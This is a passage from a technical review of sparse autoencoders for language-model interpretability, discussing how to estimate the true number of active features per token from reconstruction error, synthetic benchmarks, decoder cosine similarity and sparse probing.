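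Dense noise gives the same curve up to an L0 of 100 and then a floor. The table assumes that spare latents stay off, but in a trained SAE they would fit some of the noise. Among 32,768 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the one that best matches a given noise vector captures a little under 1% of its squared length, about 17 times what an average direction captures. Each further latent fits a little more of the noise, so the floor slopes gently downwards, and the error can keep falling as L0 rises well past the number of features. This slope would be hard to tell from a long tail of weak features using the curve alone.

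Real curves should be less sharp than these. The number of active features varies between tokens, which spreads a corner over a range of K. SAEs with K below the true count can also lower their error by learning blends of features that often occur together, instead of the right dictionary.

### Published curves and the search for a bend

In the GPT-4 formula, error falls by only about 10% with each doubling of K, so its curve doesn't resemble those with a definite number of active features. The first 32 latents explain about 1.8% of the variance each on average, the next 32 about 0.14% each, and those between 256 and 512 only 0.01% each. This pattern is consistent with a few strong features followed by a long tail of weak ones, noise, or both.

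The formula could not have reproduced a sharp drop. For a fixed n it is the sum of two powers of K, and on logarithmic axes such a sum can flatten but never steepen, whereas the curves with 100 strong features all steepen before K reaches 100. The formula's good fit is therefore evidence against a bend, and Gao and colleagues do describe clean scaling laws. A mild bend between two of their K settings might still go unnoticed, and the fit is weak evidence about counts below 32.

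They did find a bend in a much smaller model, GPT-2 Small (d = 768), where many of the trends between K and error change noticeably from about K = 256 and more clearly at K = 512. They don't take this as a sign of the true count, because as K approaches d, an SAE can do well by learning something like principal components, the directions in which activations vary most, and using them on nearly every token. When they checked the average firing rate of the 768 most active latents, they found many dense latents at the settings where the trends broke. At K = 512, the effects of removing a latent on the model's output were also no longer sparse. They therefore restrict the formula to small K. The trends showed no comparable change near K = √768, about 28, where a bend would support placing GPT-2 Small below the square-root threshold.

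The effect of width is also hard to interpret. Error falls as a power of the number of latents, and *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) gives two explanations. If each feature is a single direction and the i-th most common one appears with probability proportional to i^−(1+α), the best SAE with N latents gives one to each of the N most common features, and its loss falls as N^−α. Widening the SAE then means finding rarer features. But if some features are curved sets of points, such as circles, a wider SAE can use its extra latents to divide the same circle into shorter arcs. In the paper's model, the loss on such a feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents covering it.

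When β is smaller than α, an SAE lowers its loss more by covering common shapes than by finding rare features. In one simulation with α = 0.5 and one such shape among ordinary features, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs are in this situation, because nobody knows the true feature frequencies or shapes. One reason for optimism is that their toy SAEs stopped subdividing the shape early when points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle.

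The two explanations imply different things about the count of active features. If widening an SAE finds rare features, the narrower SAE missed features that were active at some tokens, so its L0 was too low. If widening only cuts the same circle into finer arcs, the error falls even though the SAE has found no new feature.

### The error that remains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of the reconstruction error vector x − x̂ a linear function of the activation x can predict. They ran published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B on about 247,000 activations from 300 texts.

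If a feature has no latent, its whole contribution ends up in the error. A linear map could reproduce that contribution by copying the feature's direction from x and suppressing everything else, at least if the missing features lie in a part of the space where the learned features have little effect. An error from the encoder's thresholds has no such simple relation to x. Engels and colleagues fitted the linear map on 150,000 activations and tested it on the rest. It predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector, and the share fell as SAEs got wider or L0 rose. The predicted error had a cosine of only about 0.5 with x, so the map wasn't mainly correcting for shrunken reconstructions.

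They could predict the squared length of the error even better, with the inner product of x and a single vector a explaining 70% to 95% of its variance. For example, suppose two perpendicular features have strengths 2 and 3 whenever they are active, and a is 2 times the first direction plus 3 times the second. If both are active, the inner product of a and x is 4 + 9 = 13, which is the squared length of x. The two are also equal when only one feature is active. So an error whose length is easy to predict could well be a sum of nearly perpendicular features.

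Tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly the ones that a larger SAE also reconstructed badly, and multiplying the small SAE's error by a constant predicted the larger one's quite well. Engels and colleagues split each token's error into a linearly predictable part and a nonlinear part. The linearly predictable part shrank with width. In the middle layers they studied, the nonlinear part was a roughly constant share of the total variance for SAEs with the same L0, across widths that differed by orders of magnitude. At other layers it fell somewhat with width.

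To explain this, they propose that an activation consists of sparse features plus a dense component:

x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x),

where yᵢ is the direction of feature i and wᵢ its strength. The dense component could be noise, nonlinear representations or anything else that doesn't fit in a few linear dimensions. An SAE that has learned the m most common features then has an error with three parts. These are the dense component, the features it hasn't learned, and "introduced" error, meaning the difference between the learned features' true contributions and the SAE's version of them. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linearly predictable error consists mostly of unlearned features and the dense component, and the nonlinear error mostly of introduced error.

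Experiments give some support for the split. For one SAE on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 60, the two kinds of error were about equal in size. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error did modestly worse than one trained on the other kind. It left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54%, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower for interpretability. Both kinds of error harmed the language model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

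Engels and colleagues also tested whether the linear map can measure these parts. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations, which gave them data with a known dictionary, and then removed features and added noise. The estimates correlated with the added noise at 0.98 for noise in the activation and 0.90 for noise in the reconstruction. But the method failed on data made from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time. This data had no added noise, so the linear map plus the reconstruction should have explained the same share of variance however many features they removed. Instead, the share dipped when they removed an intermediate number. They suspect that random vectors are a poor substitute for real features. They may be right, but the successful test used directions that an SAE had learned, so relying on it means assuming that the model's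 features resemble an SAE's.

### Which errors would add to the count

Unlearned features add to the true count but not to the SAE's L0, because no latent represents them. The reconstruction error alone doesn't determine how many are active, since that also depends on how much variance each one contributes. Suppose an SAE with 60 active latents explains 72% of the variance, an average of 1.2% per latent, and half of the remaining 28% comes from unlearned features. If each unlearned feature contributed 1.2%, about 12 would be active per token. If each contributed a tenth as much, about 120 would be active, and the true count would be three times the SAE's L0.

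*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) gives evidence that some of the linear error comes from missing features. It compares Google's Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, trained on broad text, with SAEs trained only on clinical text. The clinical SAEs had a smaller error, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable, as expected if a general-purpose dictionary lacks room for medical features that a specialised one can hold. The L0 of a broad SAE would then understate the number of features in use, at least on medical text. Specialising did not remove the nonlinear part of the error.

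The dense component's effect on the number of active features depends on what it consists of, which is unclear. If it is Gaussian noise, it adds nothing to the count, however much variance it accounts for. If it is a few signals present at every token, it adds those few. If it is a representation that isn't a direction, whether it counts depends on the definition of a feature.

Introduced error concerns only features the SAE has already learned, but it can include active features that the SAE fails to count. This happens when a learned feature is active and its latent stays off, for example because TopK has selected stronger latents instead. The feature's whole contribution then becomes introduced error. Two findings of Engels and colleagues are compatible with this. The nonlinear error falls when L0 rises, and replacing the encoder with a better search for the active latents at the same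 L0 cut the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. A better encoder can't help much if the limit is the number of active latents. The same results would also appear if the extra latents simply fitted noise, so they don't establish that the true count is higher.

Other sources of introduced error don't raise the number of features. A slightly wrong decoder direction or strength leaves an error at every token where the latent fires, but it adds no features. The SAE also introduces error when it approximates a curved feature with straight pieces, and this doesn't raise the number either if the curve counts as one feature.

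Removing all of the error would not settle the matter either. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves this for data with only one feature, x = av, where v has length one and a is the strength. Choose a direction u perpendicular to v, and let two latents have the directions

d₊ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u and d₋ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u.

If both fire with strength a/(2 cos θ), the parts along u cancel and the sum is exactly av (for negative a, the SAE has a second pair pointing the opposite way). The error is zero for every angle θ between 0° and 90°, so infinitely many TopK SAEs with K of 2 or more reconstruct the data perfectly while using two latents for one feature. Two of these SAEs can have dictionaries that are almost perpendicular to each other. At θ = 80°, switching off one latent of the pair leaves a squared error about eight times as large as switching off both,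 because the part along u no longer cancels. In this example K = 1 also gives zero error, so one could choose the sparser SAE. With real activations the error never reaches zero, so choosing an L0 requires another criterion, such as the shortest total description of the data.

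## Controlled experiments: synthetic data where the true number is known

With synthetic data, researchers know the true L0 and can check the directions an SAE learns. They add up features they have chosen to make artificial activation vectors, train an SAE on the vectors alone, and compare its latents with the chosen features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso base their argument for a correct L0 on experiments like these.

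### A model with five features

Their smallest model has five perpendicular features in a 20-dimensional space. Each fires on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 is 2. One feature, f₀, tends to fire with each of the other four (correlation 0.4), and those four are uncorrelated with one another.

They trained BatchTopK SAEs with L0 set to 2 and 1.8. At 2, the SAE learned the five features exactly. A fractional L0 is possible because BatchTopK sets the total number of active latents for a whole batch. At 1.8, the SAE can use 900 latents on a batch of 500 inputs, in which about 1,000 features are active. They started this SAE at the correct dictionary, but training moved it away. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of f₀ but no component of one another.

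When they changed the correlation to −0.4, the same four latents gained a negative component of f₀ instead. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso consider this case more troubling for language, where most specific topics rarely appear together. Their example is a latent for French poetry that contains a small negative "Harry Potter" component.

They also varied the correlation from −0.5 to 0.5 while keeping L0 at 1.8. Mixing rose steadily with the correlation and was zero when the correlation was zero. With the correlation fixed, mixing grew as L0 fell from 2 to 1.7, and below 1.7 the latents barely resembled the features. They saw the same pattern when they let the feature directions overlap slightly, but they had to raise L0 to 1.9 because 1.8 now damaged the SAE too much to analyse. Setting L0 too low thus seems to do more harm when there is superposition.

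### A model with fifty features

The larger model has 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations in when they fire. Their firing probabilities fall in even steps from 0.345 for the most common feature to 0.05 for the rarest. These probabilities add up to 9.9, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the true L0 as 11. They don't explain the difference, though the step that correlates the features may raise their firing rates.

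They trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 and 18. The SAE at 11 learned all the features. At 5, every latent was a blend of features, and the latents for the most common features were the worst. At 18, many latents were still correct and the rest were blends. An SAE allowed more active latents than it needs can reconstruct the same vector in many ways, for example by using two latents to represent one feature, and training only weakly favors the reconstruction that uses the true features.

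The incorrect dictionary at an L0 of 5 also reconstructs the data better than the correct one does. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built a *ground-truth SAE*, whose encoder and decoder directions are the true features. At the same L0, its mean squared error on 100,000 new samples was 4.88, against 2.73 for the trained SAE. The trained SAE had the lower error whenever L0 was below 11, so someone who ranked the two SAEs by their sparsity-reconstruction curves would reject the correct dictionary. Blending also makes a bend at the true L0 harder to see, because it lowers the trained SAE's error at small L0 and the curve then drops less as L0 increases.

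### Why too few latents reward mixing

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the result with two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂, and an SAE that has two latents but can use only one per input. The SAE is tied, which means that each latent has the same direction in the encoder and the decoder, and it has no offsets. Both latents have length one. Latent 2 points along f₂, and latent 1 points along a mixture,

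l₁ = (αf₁ + (1 − α)f₂)/√(α² + (1 − α)²).

At α = 1 the latents match the features, and smaller values of α mix f₂ into latent 1. The SAE reconstructs an input by projecting it onto the active latent, so the error is the squared length of whatever is perpendicular to that latent. Let every active feature have strength 1. If only f₁ is active, latent 1 fires and the error is

(1 − α)²/(α² + (1 − α)²).

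If both features are active, latent 1 fires again (for the values of α used here), and the error is

(1 − 2α)²/(α² + (1 − α)²).

Suppose f₁ fires alone on 40% of inputs, both features fire on 40%, and neither fires on the remaining 20%. With the correct dictionary, the SAE reconstructs f₁ perfectly when it is alone but misses f₂ entirely when both are active, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. With the mixture at α = 0.6, the error is 0.16/0.52 ≈ 0.308 when f₁ is alone and 0.04/0.52 ≈ 0.077 when both are active, so the average loss is 0.4 × 0.308 + 0.4 × 0.077 ≈ 0.154. The mixture has a lower loss because it makes small errors on both kinds of input instead of a large error on one.

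In this example f₂ fires only when f₁ does, like a more specific version of f₁, which is the arrangement that produces absorption. Latent 2 also never fires, because when both features are active the input's inner product is 1.39 with latent 1 and only 1 with latent 2. An SAE free to choose both latents could reach zero loss by pointing one along f₁ and the other along f₁ + f₂, since it could then reconstruct each input exactly with a single latent. The example therefore shows that the correct dictionary can have a higher loss than an incorrect one, but it doesn't separate the effect of a low L0 from absorption.

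The conclusion doesn't depend on this choice of probabilities, however. Suppose f₁ fires alone on 30% of inputs, f₂ alone on 30%, and both on 30%. Latent 2 reconstructs f₂ perfectly when f₂ fires alone, so those inputs add no loss. The correct dictionary has a loss of 0.3, and the mixture with α = 0.6 has a loss of about 0.115. The features are negatively correlated in this example, because each fires on 60% of inputs and independent features would fire together on 36%. The positive mixture has the lower loss even so, whereas negative correlation produced negative mixtures in the trained SAEs.

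### The general theorem and the experiments

The same conflict affects the paper's general theorem, which covers any number of perpendicular features and a tied TopK SAE without offsets. The proof starts from the correct dictionary and turns latent i slightly towards feature j, so that its direction becomes (fᵢ + εfⱼ)/√(1 + ε²). To first order in ε, the average loss changes by

−2ε · P · E[mᵢmⱼ].

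Here P is the probability that latent i fires and feature j is active but feature j's own latent misses the top K. The average E covers only the inputs where this happens, and mᵢ and mⱼ are the strengths of the two features. On all other inputs, the loss changes in proportion to ε², which is negligible for small ε. If P is above zero, a small positive ε therefore lowers the loss, so the correct dictionary isn't a local minimum.

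This agrees with the experiment in which training moved an SAE away from the correct dictionary. But the theorem implies positive mixing whenever two features sometimes fire together, because their strengths are positive and so the average product of those strengths is positive too. In the five-feature model with zero correlation, any two features fire together by chance on about 16% of inputs, and an L0 of 1.8 forces the SAE to leave out some active features. By the theorem's reasoning, positive mixing should appear there, but none did. According to a remark after the proof, ε should be negative for anti-correlated features, as in the experiments, but that would require an average of positive products to be negative.

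The mismatch probably arises because the theorem leaves out the offset b, which the paper's standard SAE adds to every reconstruction. An SAE can use b to supply the average contribution of the features it leaves out. Mixing then helps only if the missing contribution is larger or smaller than average on the inputs where latent i fires, which depends on the correlation.

If each feature fires on 40% of inputs with strength 1, and the SAE leaves out a tenth of those firings at random, then latent j is off on 64% of inputs. Feature j is active on 4/64 of those inputs, so the best offset along fⱼ is 0.0625. The unexplained part of the input along fⱼ is then 0.9375 when the SAE has left the feature out and −0.0625 when the feature is absent, and its average is zero. The table shows the average of this unexplained part over the inputs where latent i fires.

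| Share of these inputs on which feature j is active | Unexplained part, no offset | Unexplained part, best offset | Mixture that lowers the error, best offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% (positive correlation) | 0.048 | 0.0125 | positive |
| 40% (no correlation) | 0.040 | 0 | none |
| 32% (negative correlation) | 0.032 | −0.0125 | negative |

The signs match all three experimental results when the calculation includes the offset. Without the offset, a positive mixture helps in every case, which is the theorem's result. This calculation is not in the paper. It treats the omissions as random, which is roughly right for BatchTopK because it applies nearly the same cut-off to every input. Training the toy SAEs without offsets would test the explanation.

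The theorem applies whenever any input has more than K active features. This usually happens even when K equals the true L0, because the true L0 is an average. A TopK SAE then has to leave a feature out, whereas BatchTopK can use more latents on inputs with more active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their results to hold for TopK SAEs too, but didn't train any. The best K for a TopK SAE may well be above the true L0, closer to the largest number of features active on any input.

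### Decoder cosine similarity

The comparison with true features is impossible in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a sign of mixing that needs only the SAE. If many latents contain some of the same feature, their directions should overlap. They therefore compute the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. For an SAE with h latents whose decoder directions are D₁, …, D_h,

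c_dec = (2/(h(h − 1))) · Σ |cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)|,

where the sum runs over all pairs with i < j.

Their justification compares two SAEs. Let f₁, …, f_h and g be perpendicular features of length one. In one SAE, each latent points along its own feature fᵢ, so all the cosines are zero and c_dec is zero. In the other, latent i also contains some of g:

Dᵢ = √(1 − γᵢ²)·fᵢ + γᵢg.

Any two of these latents share only g, so their cosine is γᵢγⱼ. If at least two of the γᵢ are non-zero, c_dec is above zero. For example, if γᵢ is 0.2 for every latent, each pair has a cosine of 0.04.

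The proof covers only cases where several latents mix in the same features. Latents along f₁ + f₂ and f₃ + f₄ each mix two features, but they are perpendicular and add nothing to c_dec. An SAE that learned the principal components of the data would also have a c_dec of zero, because principal components are perpendicular. An SAE can therefore have a low c_dec and still have learned the wrong features, even though c_dec rises when many latents mix in the same few common features.

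In superposition, c_dec is above zero even for a correct dictionary. For random directions it is about √(2/(πd)), which is 0.13 at d = 40 and 0.017 at d = 2,304. Adding 0.04 to every cosine would raise c_dec by about 3% at d = 40 but more than double it at d = 2,304. If mixing takes the form the proof assumes, it should therefore be easier to detect in language-model activations than in a small toy model.

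In the 50-feature model, c_dec averaged over five random seeds was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs also had their lowest c_dec at about 11. Their L0 was close to the true value across a wide range of penalty coefficients, so here it was itself a fair estimate of the number of active features. This is probably because the toy features are either clearly active or absent, which leaves a wide gap for a threshold. If a language model has many faint features, there may be no such gap.

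### Superposition, narrow SAEs and changes in L0

To add superposition, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the same 50 features into 40 dimensions, and c_dec was still lowest at an L0 of roughly 11. The true L0 is above √d in both versions of the model (√100 = 10 and √40 ≈ 6.3), but this does not show that SAEs can pass the square-root threshold in the conditions that matter for language models.

In 100 dimensions the 50 directions are perpendicular, so the interference behind the √d limit is absent. In 40 dimensions the directions must overlap, but m is only 1.25 times d, so typical overlaps can be as small as 0.07, compared with about 0.16 for random directions. At an overlap of 0.07 with random signs, ten other active features of strength 1 add interference of about 0.2 to a feature's reading. The paper reports only c_dec for the 40-dimensional model and doesn't compare its latents with the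 true features, so recovery there can only be inferred from c_dec.

The runs show that, with little or no superposition, SAE training need not break down as soon as k exceeds √d. A language model with ten or a hundred times as many features as dimensions is a much harder case.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expected the SAEs with only 25 latents to learn the 25 most common features, whose firing rates sum to 7.6. They trained these SAEs with L0 between 1 and 20, and c_dec was lowest near 7.6. The latents were cleanest there but still contained parts of the 25 features that had no latent. For an SAE too narrow to hold every feature, the L0 that minimizes c_dec therefore reflects the number of active features among those it can represent, which is lower than the true L0 of the data.

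Another experiment on the 50-feature model changed L0 during training. One SAE started at an L0 of 20, moved down to 11 over the first 25,000 steps, stayed there for another 5,000, and learned the correct features. Another started at 2 and moved up to 11 on the same schedule, but many of its latents were still wrong at the end. At a low L0, latents that blend features give lower error than latents that match the true features, so the SAE learns the blends, and later steps fail to undo this. When L0 is too high, the loss doesn't push the SAE towards any particular wrong dictionary.

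This supports the common practice of starting with many active latents and reducing the number, as He and colleagues did for Llama Scope, but the practice protects an SAE only if the final L0 isn't too low. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used the same idea in a procedure that adjusts L0 automatically. Every 100 steps, it estimates how c_dec changes with L0 and moves L0 in the direction that lowers c_dec. It also has a slight bias towards lower L0, because c_dec is nearly flat just above the correct L0. The procedure worked very well in the toy models.

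### Larger synthetic benchmarks

Fifty features are very few compared with the millions that a language model may have. Other researchers use larger dictionaries but often simpler firing patterns. The sparse coding tests in *Beyond SAEs* (2026), for example, use 3,072 to 12,288 random directions, 4 to 16 times the dimension of the data. Every feature is equally likely to be active, independently of the others. This matches the assumptions of many dictionary-learning theorems, but it leaves out the correlations that determined the mixing in the five-feature model.

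In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make large synthetic data more realistic. Their standard data set has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and a true L0 of 34. A few features fire often and most fire rarely. About two-thirds of the features form 128 trees. A child feature can fire only if its more general parent does, and at most one child of each parent can fire at a time. The features also have weak random correlations. On average, each feature's largest overlap with any other is about 0.15, which they estimate is similar to what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

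They trained five kinds of SAE with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, at L0 values from 15 to 45. They scored each latent as a detector of the feature it matched best. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is active. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the latent catches. F1 combines the two into a score of at most 1.

Raising L0 improved recall and reduced precision. The best F1 at any L0 was about 0.88, from Matryoshka SAEs, which also train nested subsets of the latents to reconstruct the input on their own. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels, one for each of the 4,096 most common features, averaged 0.974. So the activations contain information that an inner product and a threshold can read but the SAEs miss. This is partly because the SAEs are narrow, and training pushes a narrow SAE to blend features even at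 the best L0. The researchers used an L0 of 25 for their later tests because it seemed to suit most of the designs. This is below 34, which is consistent with the results for narrow SAEs in the toy model.

Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance in the benchmark but had poor F1 scores, and their directions matched the true features badly. When the researchers reduced the dimension to increase the overlap between features, the other SAEs explained less variance, while the matching-pursuit SAEs explained more and recovered the features less well. Matching-pursuit SAEs can apparently use accidental overlaps between directions to fit the data. The smaller rise in loss that Vompa measured with matching pursuit on Qwen3-4B may therefore not mean that the method found better features.

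F1 fell for every design as the researchers made each feature's strength vary more, because a weak firing looks much like interference from other features. Counting weak features in a real model would presumably be at least as hard.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ran four SAE designs on the same benchmark, with 20 or 100 active latents. It measured recovery as the average cosine similarity between the true features and their closest matches in the SAE.

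| SAE design | Variance explained at 20 | Recovery at 20 | Variance explained at 100 | Recovery at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

Random directions would score about 0.15, so several of these SAEs learned little about the true features even though they explained more than three-quarters of the variance. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 explained almost the same share of variance, but their recovery scores were 0.644 and 0.489.

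All four designs did better with 100 active latents, about three times the true L0, than with 20. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that recovery is best at the true L0, although an L0 between 20 and 100 might have done better than either. It does match the toy results in that too many active latents did less damage than too few. The designs also ranked differently than in the earlier runs, where Matryoshka SAEs recovered features best. The two studies used different training settings, which evidently affect the results.

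### Combinations that the SAE has not seen

Barin-Pacela and colleagues also measured what SAEs recover when features appear in combinations not seen in training. One target feature appears only with half of the other features in training, and only with the remaining half in the test. An SAE should handle the new combinations if it has learned the target's own direction, but not if it has learned a mix of that direction and those of the features it appeared with in training. Each vector has 3 to 10 active features, with strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the dictionaries have 50 to 10,000 features.

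With 100 features in 47 dimensions and 10 active, a TopK SAE learned most of the directions well. Its decoder had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true dictionary. It did this with k above √47 ≈ 6.9 and with m about twice d, which is rather more superposition than in the 40-dimensional toy model. But only 49% of the latents that fired matched active features.

With 5,000 features, the TopK SAE fired about 10 latents per vector, which is the correct number, but only 3% of them were right. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs fired about 120 and 300 latents, and fewer than 1% were right. Matching the true L0 is therefore not evidence that an SAE has learned the correct dictionary.

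The failure at 5,000 features may be due in large part to a lack of data. The experiments that varied dictionary size used only 5,000 training vectors. With 10 of 5,000 features active in each vector, a typical feature fired about ten times in the training set. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested up to 100,000 vectors, but with a dictionary of 100 features. There, the SAEs improved little or got worse with more data, while classical dictionary learning went from poor to nearly perfect recovery between 100 and 1,000 vectors. By comparison, the SynthSAEBench runs used 200 million vectors, and the toy models used 15 million.

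The table sets out the sizes of the main experiments.

| Data | d | m | Features active | √d | Recovery by SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five perpendicular features | 20 | 5 | 2 on average | 4.5 | exact at the true L0 |
| Fifty perpendicular features | 100 | 50 | 11 on average | 10 | exact at the true L0 |
| Fifty overlapping features | 40 | 50 | 11 on average | 6.3 | inferred from c_dec |
| Test on new combinations | 47 | 100 | 10 | 6.9 | decoder cosine 0.93 (TopK) |
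| SynthSAEBench | 768 | 16,384 | 34 on average | 27.7 | best F1 about 0.88 |

### Checking the tests that researchers use on real models

Synthetic data can also show whether the scores used to evaluate SAEs on real models track dictionary quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data (five designs at seven values of L0) and added an SAE built from the true features. The tests resembled those in SAEBench, a standard set of evaluations. In sparse probing, for example, a classifier has to detect a labelled concept from only a few latents. In the synthetic version, the concept could be whether a particular feature is firing.

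One SAEBench score measures how well removing latents removes a misleading association from a classifier. When the test removed many latents, this score was negatively correlated with the true quality of the SAE. The most reliable score in the audit, which also included SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, was a version of sparse probing that uses 113 data sets instead of 5. Even this version did not reliably distinguish variants of the same SAE design, so it is probably more reliable for identifying an L0 far from the best value than for choosing between two nearby values.

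## Measurement: attempts to infer the true number in real language models

Estimating a real model's true L0 requires a property that should distinguish the correct dictionary from incorrect ones. Researchers have tried several such properties on small models with activation dimensions between 768 and 2,304, and their estimates range from about 200 to more than 2,000 active features per token.

### Overlap between decoder directions

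Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested c_dec, the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, on synthetic data and then applied it to two open models. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents at many values of L0 on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. They trained each SAE on 500 million tokens and used three random seeds per setting. For layer 12 of Gemma, they used a billion tokens and also trained JumpReLU SAEs. The method assumes that the model's own feature directions are nearly perpendicular, so that any extra overlap between latents comes from feature mixing.

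For Llama, c_dec had a clear minimum, as in the toy models. For layer 5 of Gemma, c_dec rose sharply at low L0 but was nearly flat over a long range above that, and its minimum fell somewhere in the flat part. The estimate therefore uses the "elbow", the point just before c_dec jumps as L0 decreases. The elbow is at an L0 near 200 in both models.

On layer 12, c_dec was lowest at an L0 of about 200 for the BatchTopK SAEs and 250 to 300 for the JumpReLU SAEs, so the two designs give estimates up to 50% apart. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for this layer at 200 to 250. They also plot curves for layer 20 but don't state a value.

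A curve that is steep below the elbow and flat above it is decent evidence against low values of L0 but weak evidence against high ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concede this and recommend using c_dec to rule out clearly wrong settings, especially ones that are too low, rather than to find a precise optimum.

The metric is also far more sensitive to common features than to rare ones. Mixing one common feature into every latent with a coefficient of 0.2 more than doubles c_dec at Gemma's dimension. Mixing it into a tenth of the latents would affect only 1% of the pairs and raise c_dec by one or two percent. So the elbow may mark the L0 at which an SAE can represent the most common features with separate latents. A long tail of rare or faint features could lie beyond the elbow and hardly change the curve.

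If Gemma has many more features at a layer than the SAE's width of 32,768, the toy experiments with narrow SAEs suggest that an elbow at 200 includes only the active features that the SAE can represent. The shortfall depends on how often the missing features fire. Suppose the model has a million features whose firing rates are inversely proportional to their rank, except that the few most common fire on every token. If an average of 200 of the 32,768 most common features were active on each token, about 280 of the million would be active. Repeating the sweep at several widths would show whether the elbow rises in this way.

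Finally, the right dictionary may not be the one with the least overlap. If "Christmas" and "December" have similar directions, as in Vompa's example, they would raise c_dec even in a perfect SAE. This wouldn't shift the minimum if it added the same amount at every L0, but it would if some SAEs learned the overlapping directions and others split them into perpendicular ones.

### An L0 that is too high and too low at once

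As a second check on layer 12, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted the distribution of inner products between training activations and all the decoder directions. Most latents are irrelevant to any given token, so most of these values should be close to zero. If a latent contains bits of other features, its direction will have positive or negative inner products with the activations of many unrelated tokens, which widens the distribution.

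The distribution around zero was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. This is consistent with a true number of active features between the extremes. But at 750 the distribution was even narrower than at 200, with an additional hump of strong projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that at 750 some latents have become cleaner while others have begun to mix features.

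They explain this with firing thresholds. After training, a BatchTopK SAE applies a single threshold to all latents. If that threshold is 3, a latent whose feature has a strength of about 2 when present never fires, while a latent that often picks up interference of strength 4 fires when its feature is absent. Raising L0 lowers the threshold, which helps the first latent and harms the second. JumpReLU SAEs learn a threshold for each latent, and at high L0 they had lower c_dec and much better probing scores than BatchTopK SAEs. If this explanation is right, the L0 at the minimum is a compromise between latents that fire too much and latents that fire too little, and it would be close to the true average only if the two kinds of error roughly cancel.

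Part of the hump may have a simpler cause. Of 32,768 latents, 0.6% fire at an L0 of 200 and 2.3% at an L0 of 750. A plot of all the projections should therefore show more strong positive values at the higher L0, even if no latent has changed.

The usual curves of reconstruction error have no elbow like the one in c_dec. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found a smooth trade-off between sparsity and accuracy at every setting. The paper treats the lack of a "knee" as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, but notes that confirming this would take many more experiments. The toy models weaken this argument, since blending can hide the knee even when a correct decomposition exists.

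### The peak in sparse-probing scores

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared c_dec with sparse probing, using Kantamneni and colleagues' benchmark of more than 100 labelled classification tasks. Each classifier could use 16 latents in the tests on layers 12 and 20. In Llama and in layers 5 and 12 of Gemma, probing scores peaked around the elbow of c_dec, near an L0 of 200.

Probing for labelled concepts may give indirect evidence of how many features are active. The argument is that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns blended latents, and a classifier that can use only 16 of them has trouble separating a concept from whatever they blend it with. Probing also uses human labels and the latents' firing, which c_dec ignores, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone. In Chanin's audit of SAE benchmarks on synthetic data, a probing test with many data sets tracked dictionary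 quality better than the other scores did.

But the peak depends on which concepts the benchmark tests. People chose the labels, and most are probably broad properties such as topic or sentiment, which a model represents strongly. The score peaks at the L0 where an SAE handles those features best. If 500 faint features were also active at each token, capturing them would barely change the score, because the benchmark would have no labels for them. The peak could also depend on how many latents the classifier may use. A concept that one latent covers at one L0 may need several at another, so the score may peak at a different L0 with a limit of 1 latent than with a limit of 100.

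Other measures of usefulness favor different values of L0. On GPT-2 Small, Gao and colleagues found that as L0 rose, their probing score improved and removing a single latent had sparser effects on the model's output. Explanations of the latents based on token patterns got worse. These trends held until L0 neared the model's dimension of 768. The results favor a low L0 for simple explanations and an L0 of several hundred for probing.

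The peak can also fall below the true count, because the best L0 for a narrow SAE is lower than the true L0, as in SynthSAEBench. Gemma's SAEs are probably too narrow as well, so a peak at 200 would more likely be too low than too high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that earlier studies by Kantamneni and colleagues and by Bussmann and colleagues also found that SAEs with low L0 do worse on downstream tasks. This supports the view that L0 is too low in many published SAEs. The figure of 200 comes from one pair of researchers using one SAE width and two small models, and it seems not to have been independently replicated.

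### Matching the length of the activation

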